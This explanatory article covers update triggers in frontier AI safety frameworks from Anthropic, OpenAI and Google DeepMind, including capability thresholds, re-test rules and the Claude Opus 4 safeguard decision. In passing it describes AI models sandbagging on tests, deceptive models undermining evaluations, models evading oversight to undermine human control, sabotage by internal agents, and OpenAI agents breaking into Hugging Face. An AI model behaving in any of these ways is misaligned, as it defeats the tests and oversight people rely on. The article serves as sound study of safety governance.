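# Update triggers in frontier AI safety frameworks: when tests or new evidence require stronger safeguards

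## What a safety framework is and what an update trigger does

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable ("frontier") AI models sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the company will then apply. Among leading developers, Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework.

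These companies release new models every few months, and a conclusion about one model may not hold for the next. A framework therefore needs rules for revisiting old conclusions. One such rule is an update trigger, a stated condition that, once met, requires the developer to retest a model, change its safeguards or review the framework. Safeguards are any measures that lower the risk from a model, such as filters against misuse, security against theft, monitoring, isolation from the internet and limits on who may use it.

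The underlying idea is the if-then commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post introducing a later edition of the company's 2023 policy, describes it this way: if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. When Anthropic wrote the first edition, language models were essentially chat interfaces, and the company wanted to commit in advance to addressing dangers that no model yet posed. Such a commitment is fairly easy to make because the company doesn't have to add the safeguards until the danger is near. The difficulty is that someone has to notice when a model has exceeded the specified level.

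### One threshold and its safeguards

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, sets one such threshold at AI systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.

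For models past that line, Anthropic commits to maintaining a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Classifiers, which are separate AI models, screen users' prompts and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Trusted users can get exemptions. Testers inside and outside the company look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the classifiers. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without any filter. In the 2024 edition of its framework, Anthropic explained that it required these safeguards because such a capability could greatly increase the number of people able to do the damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset that increase.

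The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough from the threshold, or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was complete. Anthropic activated those safeguards in May 2025.

Other developers set roughly the same threshold but measure against different baselines. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares their wording in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind looks for additional expected harm "at severe scale" over a baseline without generative AI. With a 2021 baseline, a new model's help counts in full even if last year's models already offered the same help. If developers compared each new model with whatever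 is on the market today, risk could build up over successive releases without any one of them crossing the threshold.

To judge whether a model has reached a threshold, developers run capability evaluations, which test what it can do in a risky domain such as biology, hacking or AI research. METR lists the biology evaluations Anthropic ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model: trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and a public benchmark named LAB-Bench. These evaluations are proxies, because nobody can stage the event that the threshold describes.

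The results also depend on elicitation, the effort (prompting, tools, fine-tuning) that testers spend on getting a model to show its full ability. A poorly elicited model can score low even if it is dangerous, and then a trigger that depends on the score will not fire. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-N, where testers take the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's abilities was low, and it may have been right.

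### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the concept of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on September 19 of that year. Its central commitment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the AI governance research centre GovAI, was that Anthropic would halt development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from "low" to "critical". Under its central rule, reproduced in the March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at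 a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish similar protocols; four more joined later. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents by law.

METR had counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, all of which provide for updating the policy over time. Only nine define capability thresholds, eight state conditions for halting development, and seven commit the developer to eliciting a model's full capabilities in its tests. By METR's count, the three without thresholds belong to Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

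### What a trigger changes

A developer can revise its judgement about a model, the safeguards on that model, or the framework itself. News reports tend to describe all three as a company "updating its safety policy". OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model whose hacking abilities it assessed in 2026, helps show the differences because all three revisions were under way within a few weeks.

OpenAI's judgement of the model changed first, while the threshold stayed the same. OpenAI had said that Astra might reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the higher of the two thresholds in its framework. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, that the model did meet the threshold. This meant that Astra, if suitably equipped, could discover unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets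 without human direction.

That conclusion affected which safeguards the model needed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model at the lower threshold, "High", and also during development for a model at Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra had neared the Critical threshold and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

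Each of these revisions has its own kind of trigger:

- A re-test trigger leads to a new round of capability evaluations, and through them to a fresh judgement about the model.
- A safeguard trigger leads to stronger protection for a model, or to a pause until the protection exists.
- A review trigger leads to a reassessment of the framework document.

A trigger's type depends on what must happen when it is met, so a company can change the type while watching for much the same thing. Anthropic did this in October 2024, when it turned a safeguard trigger into a re-test trigger. Its 2023 policy had treated autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help, as a reason to impose higher safeguards. The new edition made autonomous capabilities a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would evaluate the model further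 and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but the safeguards would no longer follow automatically. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explains that it had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats, and that it no longer believed these capabilities, at the levels first considered, called for ASL-3.

One trigger can also set off another. In March 2025 Anthropic committed to reconsidering its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards.

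A developer can also change its judgement without a new test. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, it had published a system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, and judged that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. But a trigger that depends only on tests of finished models would have missed this change in judgement.

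### The parts of a trigger

A well-specified trigger settles five matters:

- what the developer observes, which could be a test score, an incident, the computation spent on training or simply the date;
- the level that counts;
- who decides whether the observation has reached that level;
- the deadline, and the event from which it runs;
- the action that follows.

Some levels are numerical, such as those in the 2024 edition of Anthropic's framework, which called for comprehensive new tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Effective compute, a rough measure of how far a model has advanced, is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so three times the computation with algorithms three times as efficient makes nine times the effective compute.

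A developer can also set the trigger at an early-warning threshold, a lower level that a model should reach before the capability threshold, so that there is time to act. The distance between the two is the safety buffer. A policy can specify a precise buffer that the developer cannot reliably measure. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scaling, but Anthropic conceded a year later that its evaluations in one domain had not aimed to establish it, because its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence.

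When OpenAI announced its 2025 framework, it described how an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and added an "ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy covers risks that models the company uses internally could pose through automated research or high-stakes misalignment, where a model with access to sensitive systems might sabotage them. If Anthropic determines that these risks significantly exceed those of all the models it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

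| Part | OpenAI's clause | Anthropic's clause |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer observes | "New evidence" of any kind | The risks of an internally deployed model, in two named areas |
| Level that counts | None | Risks that "significantly exceed" those of all models already analysed in public |
| Who decides | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic; the clause names no person or body |
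| Deadline | None | 30 days from the company's determination |
| Action | Reassess the safeguards | Publish an analysis of the model's risks |

An outsider could not use OpenAI's wording to show that the company had missed a reassessment, because "new evidence" is too vague to determine which security papers, if any, would count. The wording comes from a summary, where some looseness is normal.

Anthropic's clause is much better, but it also has weaknesses. It doesn't define "significantly" with a number. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, and the clause sets no deadline for that, so a model could be in use inside the company for some time before the 30 days begin. A precise clause can also be weak, and this one requires Anthropic to publish something within a month but not to add any safeguards. It fits somewhat loosely with the re-test triggers because it requires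 a new judgement about a model.

Under almost every framework, the company itself decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each risk report, a periodic document in which the developer argues how much risk its current models pose and why. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, must also approve the report. Changes to the policy need the board's approval in consultation with the trust. Outside reviewers can comment on the risk reports, and in some cases the policy requires their review, but the company makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model may move from research to internal use,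 and another before public release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has an oversight role.

### Too loose and too tight

A trigger is too loose if it fires late or never when the danger is real, and too tight if it fires when nothing is wrong. A single set of tests can produce both errors. When Anthropic gave up prespecified evaluations in 2024, it argued that they could miss emerging risks and could also be "overly conservative" about the level that mattered.

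Update triggers are often late because the measurements they rely on are slow. Careful experiments on people tend to be lagging indicators, which show a change only after it has happened. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory to get better evidence on biological risk. The results were ambiguous, and studies like this take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A trigger that depended on such a trial would always be based on results from an older model.

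An overly tight trigger wastes money and attention. Anthropic later judged its 2023 replication threshold too tight because it would have imposed ASL-3 on models that did not need it. Strong safeguards also add computing overhead, which Constantin put at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. Anthropic also found that a three-month testing cycle led its teams to run frequent evaluations instead of more thorough ones.

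It can be hard to tell which error has occurred. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but the passes are not strong evidence that the risk is high. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity". When its models had clearly approached a threshold but it could not establish whether they had passed it, Anthropic put the safeguards in place anyway, without knowing whether the alarm was timely or false.

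## When a developer must test a model again

A capability evaluation shows what a model could do on the day of the test. Afterwards the developer may train the model further, give it better tools or release it to people who find better ways of using it, and at some point the result no longer supports the conclusion drawn from it. Developers use re-test triggers to try to define that point in advance. They have tied these triggers to four things: growth in effective compute, the passage of time, a jump in the score on a quick test, and a change in how they deploy the model.

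The frameworks of 2023 and 2024 mostly required developers to test a model again after its compute had grown by a set multiple or a set time had passed. By 2026 the largest developers had replaced the compute multiples with their own judgement of whether a model had changed significantly. The newer triggers cover more of the ways models now improve, but outsiders can no longer easily tell when a company has missed a required test.

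### Compute and the calendar

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for evaluations before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change". This included testing whenever effective compute more than doubled or OpenAI made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. According to METR, the South Korean internet company Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, using the amount of computing as an indicator of performance.

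Compute is a convenient measure for deciding when to test a model again. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before the run starts, so it can schedule tests in advance, and it doesn't need to design a new evaluation to find out whether a test is due.

How often a given multiple fires depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows G-fold in a year, then after t months it has grown by a factor of G^(t/12). A k-fold trigger fires when that factor reaches k. Solving for t gives the number of months between tests:

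t = 12 × ln k / ln G

The growth rates in this table are illustrations, not measurements of any company.

| Trigger | Months between tests if G = 5 | Months between tests if G = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI, 2023) | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 4x (Anthropic, 2023 and 2024) | 10.3 | 6.1 |
| 6x (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 13.4 | 7.9 |

With 15-fold annual growth, each of the three triggers requires a test at least once a year. With fivefold growth, a company that relied only on the 6x trigger could go more than a year without a test.

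The same arithmetic shows which half of a combined trigger will usually come first. A fourfold rise every six months is a 16-fold rise in a year, so if effective compute grows more slowly than that, a six-month deadline arrives before a 4x threshold is reached. For Naver's sixfold threshold to regularly come before its quarterly test, effective compute would have to grow by a factor of 6^4, or about 1,300, in a year. In practice the calendar would set nearly all of Naver's tests, and the sixfold threshold would bring a test forward only after a very large jump.

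Effective compute also rises less evenly in practice than the formula assumes. Suppose a company trains a model with ten times the effective compute of the last one it tested. A 2x trigger requires tests of checkpoints (intermediate versions saved during training) at two, four and eight times the old level. A 4x trigger requires only one test, at four times the old level. The finished model has two and a half times the compute of that checkpoint, so it doesn't trigger another test. The company would need a separate rule, such as a test before every release, to ensure that it tested the model it sold.

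Under the 2024 edition and its 2025 revisions, Anthropic would first run a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed the full evaluation. As METR quotes the text, the standard was whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo comprehensive tests. A model could meet it through the fourfold rise, judged by automated tests in risky domains, or through six months of accumulated improvements. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment at his discretion. Otherwise, Anthropic considered no further testing necessary.

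The six-month interval was a stopgap. Anthropic said it used calendar time because it did not yet have a way to measure the effect of these improvements. The interval is the same length whether researchers make only minor adjustments or find a much better training method.

But a fixed interval makes it easy to check whether a developer tested on time. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. If the policy had promised only "regular" evaluations, the delay would not have counted as a lapse. The company said it had used the extra days to refine the tests and that the lapse posed minimal risk. That is probably right, since three days is about 3% of a three-month interval and Anthropic still found its models sufficiently far from the thresholds. Anthropic concluded from this and other small lapses that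 its policy needed more flexibility, and the new version extended the interval from three months to six.

### Cheap tests as tripwires

A developer can also run a quick automated benchmark and use a high score to trigger slower, more expensive tests. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, did this in its 2024 policy. According to the text METR reproduces, the trigger is a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, at the end of a training run. Magic must then add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy before it releases the model or develops it substantially further. If the evaluations aren't ready by then, Magic commits to halting development until they are.

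METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the leading developers, lists a score of 48.8% for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench problems from April to June 2024. Magic's 50% tripwire was therefore at about the level of a leading model of the time. That is a sensible threshold for a company that is catching up, because the inexpensive test only has to show that the company is no longer behind.

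The template generalises the idea by having a developer set maximum scores on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and on benchmarks more closely related to the dangers, such as questions about laboratory protocols. A model counts as "pre-frontier" only if it scores below all of these maximums and the developer has not trained it specially on chemical or biological data. METR advises setting the maximums conservatively. On the protocol questions, for example, human experts score 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%, and the maximum should be significantly below both.

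Once a model has passed a tripwire set at a fixed score, such as 50%, the developer can't use that tripwire to decide when to test later models. Under METR's template, the developer therefore runs the full evaluation on the first model that exceeds any of the scores. It then repeats the evaluation for any model with four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months.

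G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below a capability threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitively below that threshold. This saves a smaller developer a lot of work, but any error in the original evaluation carries over to G42's model. If the benchmarks are too general, they could also miss a model's unusual strength in one dangerous area.

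Microsoft runs a "leading indicator assessment" during pre-training (the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text), when pre-training ends, and before deployment. It then repeats the assessment at least every six months to detect later improvements. Any model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment.

These practices have become fairly common, judging by the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry association of leading developers. Some developers let a model skip the assessments if its training computation falls below a set amount, unless it is a specialised model, such as one trained mainly on biological sequences. For larger runs, the assessment and research teams consider in advance whether a jump in capability is likely, looking at changes in architecture or algorithms, the planned computation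 and whether the model will be a major launch.

During the run, the teams can watch for benchmark scores that depart from the pattern of earlier models. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably predict what a model will be able to do in the real world from a given benchmark gain. A surprisingly high or low score is still a reason to investigate. If the score is low, the test setup may be broken, or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

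### When the model stays the same but its use changes

A developer can make a model more dangerous without improving it. The second edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any significant change in deployment conditions that makes the existing reports on a model "no longer reasonably applicable". METR quotes the examples of allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features.

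Releasing a model's weights would call for a new test, because a test of a filtered chat service shows little about what someone with the weights could do. They can remove the filters and train the model to stop refusing, and the company can't take the weights back. The Frontier Model Forum lists the reversibility of a release among the considerations for timing an assessment. If a company can quickly modify or withdraw a deployment, it can gather some evidence while the model is in use. The Forum adds that this mainly helps with risks that grow gradually and does little about sudden, severe harm.

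OpenAI's clause also covers some upgrades, including distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) if their abilities rise unexpectedly. Amazon promises to re-evaluate deployed models before any major update that could meaningfully enhance their underlying capabilities.

A trigger tied to public release can come too late. Misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide access, so the Frontier Model Forum thinks developers can address it close to release. In its view, other risks can arise earlier. A model that acts autonomously could do something unexpected inside the company, a deceptive one could undermine the tests themselves, and a sophisticated attacker could steal the weights during training. For these risks, the trigger is the training run or the first internal use. OpenAI's framework covers significant agents that the company deploys only internally, if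 they represent a substantial increase in capability. By November 2026, the company also had the safety review described earlier, which takes place before internal use.

### Why compute stopped being a good guide

Compute multiples made sense when models improved mainly because developers trained bigger ones. Models always improved in other ways too, and these became much more important with reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Developers improve these models after pre-training with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers or actions. They can also give a finished model better tools or let it use more computation on each answer. When OpenAI announced its 2025 framework, it said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs".

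In principle a company could convert all of this into effective compute. Tom Davidson and colleagues attempted the conversion in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which METR cites to explain its six-month re-test. They surveyed techniques such as tool use, better prompting and choosing the best of several answers, and estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same benchmark improvement. For most techniques the estimate was more than 5x, and for some it was more than 20x. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

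If those estimates are roughly right, one ordinary improvement could be worth more than a step of Anthropic's 4x trigger, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a new model. But each technique helps with particular tasks, and the gains don't simply multiply when a developer combines several. The estimates also predate reasoning models, so they are probably a poor guide to the size of today's gains.

OpenAI described this problem in its first framework, published in 2023. In one of the framework's example scenarios, the safety team discovers a much more effective prompting technique and now expects the next model to reach "critical" cybersecurity risk within six months. No model in the scenario has used additional training computation, so the rule to test after each doubling would not have applied. A test would still have been required because the framework also called for testing "as often as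 needed."

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers should adopt perplexity as a common metric, which would measure what training achieves instead of what goes into it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and a lower value means better predictions. Pachocki published some of OpenAI's internal measurements to start the comparison. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the logarithm of the perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the older model was on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the newer one as someone choosing among 2.2.

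As a trigger, this score would have an advantage over effective compute. It would directly reflect better data and algorithms, so nobody would have to estimate how efficient the algorithms were. But like effective compute, it misses gains made after pre-training. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki acknowledged chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity even though it leads to a "drastic increase in capabilities".

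Fixed steps have another problem. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, smaller drops in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If so, a rule that required a new test after every drop of, say, 0.05 would allow larger leaps between tests as models became more capable.

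Comparisons between companies are also hard, because developers train on different mixtures of data and measure perplexity on different texts. Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection, according to PYMNTS. Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity alongside other measurements, but he did not propose an initial limit or a date. No company has yet adopted perplexity as a trigger.

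### What replaced the fixed multiples

The companies that began with compute multiples have moved to broader conditions.

| Developer | Early trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 2x effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | Any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses (2025) |
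| Anthropic | 4x effective compute, or three months (2023); 4x or six months (2024) | Risk reports at set intervals, plus the 30-day rule for internal models with significantly higher risks (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | 6x effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning (2024) | First external deployment of a new frontier model, then any version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" (version 3.0, 2025) |
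| Magic | 50% on LiveCodeBench (2024) | The same clause, as of December 2025 |

Google DeepMind reasons that a material change in a model's abilities may undermine the argument for why its risks were acceptable, so the company should examine that argument again. This obligation lasts until it retires the model or deploys a more capable one. To detect such changes, it runs automated benchmarks and other evaluations, for example after a pre-training or post-training run and on several candidates for a release.

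The new approach still depends on measurement, but measures more often. OpenAI built a growing suite of automated evaluations to keep up with its faster releases, and has experts carry out "deep dives" to ensure that the automated tests measure the right things. These expert checks are important because poor automated tests will miss changes in a model's capabilities even if they are run every day.

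Testing during development can lead a company to a new judgement within days, as it did with Astra, OpenAI's model with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, says the company had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out critical capabilities, based on internal evaluations from "the past few days" and expert assessments. The tests succeeded in identifying the abilities before the model's release, although they don't reveal how long Astra had already possessed them.

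OpenAI then applied the same idea to a model it had not yet trained. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Meanwhile, it trained and evaluated smaller-scale models to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. The size of the planned run was a reason to test first, much as in the old compute rules, but OpenAI did not publish a compute multiple.

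How often a company can test a model depends on the type of test. Automated comparisons with earlier models take days, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Closer tests of whether a model removes a specific obstacle to causing harm take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first findings are worrying. Simulations of an entire attack, such as trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model, are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for each release. Even the three-month interval of a 2x trigger leaves ample time for automated tests, but very little for a trial with human participants. A framework that promises only "an evaluation" doesn't specify which of these tests the company will run.

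"Plausible chance" and "material increase" also make it hard for an outsider to show that a re-test is overdue, as does OpenAI's "new evidence" clause. Under the 2023 rules, a three-day delay was enough to count as a breach.

A developer can combine the two approaches. Microsoft's framework uses repeated lightweight tests during development and a maximum interval of six months, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers also allows for several kinds of trigger point, including time and training compute. The frequent tests can catch a sudden improvement between scheduled tests. The fixed interval applies even if a company has persuaded itself that nothing material has changed, and it's the part that outsiders can enforce.

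## How a test result leads to stronger safeguards

To turn a test score into a decision about safeguards, a company has to judge how reliable the test was, how close the model is to a capability threshold and what protection the model needs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published rules for doing this. All three have also had models whose dangerous abilities they could neither confirm nor rule out, and they usually strengthened the safeguards without waiting for proof.

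### From a score to a decision

Under the 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first runs a set of automated tests on every covered model. For these tests, it sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, levels of performance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group.

The group can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive". Deep dives include red-teaming (experts trying to get harmful help out of the model), laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. If the model stayed below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. A score above them isn't enough on its own to conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, because the group also considers how sound the tests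 were and any other evidence it has.

If the model has crossed the threshold, the group reviews a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and the safeguards against each, and describes how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group can then recommend deployment, more testing of the safeguards, or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation.

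If a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, OpenAI begins work on the safeguards before anyone makes a formal determination.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 used the same two kinds of report, as OpenAI acknowledges. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) has a similar sequence.

| Step | Anthropic (2025 policy) | OpenAI (2025 framework) | Google (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
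| First signal | The model is "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested | A score above an indicative threshold | The model reaches an "alert threshold" |
| Closer assessment | Comprehensive tests, including expert red-teaming | A deep dive, if the Safety Advisory Group asks for one | An assessment of how close the model is to the capability threshold, with outside experts "as needed" |
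| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The "appropriate governance function" |

Google doesn't say who makes up its "appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 review by a member of GovAI's team, criticises the framework for leaving out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

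The companies also differ on when the safeguards must be ready. OpenAI's requirements for a Critical model apply during development, whereas Google requires its safeguards against misuse only before an external release. Google does need adequate security for the model's weights before it can continue development.

### Early-warning thresholds at Google

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). It also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to give early warning that a model may reach a CCL before the next full assessment.

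The faster a company's models improve and the less often it assesses them, the lower its alert threshold has to be. Suppose Google could measure a dangerous ability on a 100-point scale, with the CCL at 70. If its models gained two points a month and it fully assessed them every six months, a model could gain 12 points between assessments, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 58. If progress doubled to four points a month, Google would have to lower the threshold to 46 or assess its models every three months. In its framework, Google says it "may" test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes the safety buffer too small, which is a fairly weak commitment.

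When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. This early warning is meant to give the company time to prepare before the model reaches the CCL. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL, and it responded by speeding up its work on safeguards.

Under the response plan, Google may also update the alert threshold to keep the safety buffer appropriate if it decides that the risk is acceptable and that the model remains "distant" from the CCL. This makes sense if a model passed an alert test that turned out to be too easy. But it also allows Google to respond to an alert by raising the threshold, and an outsider would need to see the assessment to know whether that was justified.

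On April 17, 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) to its Frontier Safety Framework. These levels should help Google spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to the post *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

Alert thresholds and TCLs are both lower than a CCL. Reaching an alert threshold means a model may be approaching a CCL, whereas a model at a TCL already creates a "significant" but not "severe" risk and calls for safeguards in proportion to that risk. A model could therefore reach a TCL and need new safeguards even if Google expected it never to reach the CCL.

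Of the two levels so far, one covers models that help people with low to medium resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that cause significant harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this second level if it can learn enough about its own deployment, and get around basic oversight well enough, that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then assesses the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model internally. If the risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

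The GovAI reviewer welcomed the new levels because they require Google to manage some risks before they become severe. But the TCL and the CCL for chemical and biological attacks differ essentially in one word, "significant" or "severe", and Google doesn't explain the boundary between the two. To tell which level a model had reached, evaluators would have to estimate how bad a hypothetical attack would be.

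### Two burdens of proof

Companies need a rule for inconclusive test results. They can strengthen safeguards either once they have shown that a model has a dangerous capability or whenever they cannot rule it out.

Suppose that, on the same 100-point scale with a threshold of 70, a test result can be wrong by up to 10 points in either direction. A company that acts only when it can show that a model has the capability would act at a score of 80, while a company that acts unless it can rule the capability out would act at 60. If each new model scores five points higher than the last, the second company strengthens its safeguards four releases earlier.

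The choice also affects how much a company gains from better tests. If the margin of error falls to five points, a company that has to show the capability before adding safeguards acts at a score of 75, and one that has to rule it out to avoid adding them acts at 65. More accurate tests therefore bring safeguards forward in the first case and delay them in the second. A company that wants to avoid the cost of safeguards has a reason to improve its tests only in the second case, because in the first it benefits from uncertainty. Real capability thresholds don't come with a neat scale or a known margin of error, so people at the company have to estimate both.

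Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" a capability threshold. An inconclusive test was therefore enough to require them.

OpenAI's 2025 framework mostly requires evidence that a model has a capability before stronger safeguards apply. Its safeguards cover models that "reach" or "cross" a threshold, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether that has happened. The framework is more cautious in treating any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and in requiring additional safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical threshold. In practice, OpenAI has repeatedly applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out a capability.

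Google's general rule also requires a positive finding. Google considers the risk acceptable if its assessment indicates that a model has reached neither a TCL nor a CCL. The level for stealth and situational awareness is an exception. A model reaches that level when it has enough of both that Google can't rule out that it would undermine human control, even if Google hasn't shown that it would.

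### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's first use of its ASL-3 safeguards. The decision began with an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic had concluded that this model was far enough below its threshold for chemical and biological weapons not to need the safeguards. But the model had improved on some proxies for making biological weapons, and Anthropic expected the model's successors to soon be near or past the threshold.

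After that launch, Anthropic decided to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model whether or not that model needed them. It wanted the safeguards to be ready before a model needed them, and expected to have to refine them through use. About three months later, it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards in place, so the public never had access to the model without them.

By then Anthropic had also found that Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tasks, including tests of acquiring a virus. The model's behaviour in sessions with expert red-teamers was more concerning, and some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. These findings did not show that Opus 4 could significantly help someone build a weapon. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the model and might return to the weaker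 ASL-2 safeguards if they proved sufficient.

Anthropic did not apply the same precaution to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, because it judged that the model had made more modest gains and did not approach the threshold. It also ruled out the need for the stricter ASL-4 safeguards on Opus 4. Both judgements were about how far each model was from a threshold, but Anthropic gave no numerical minimum for that distance.

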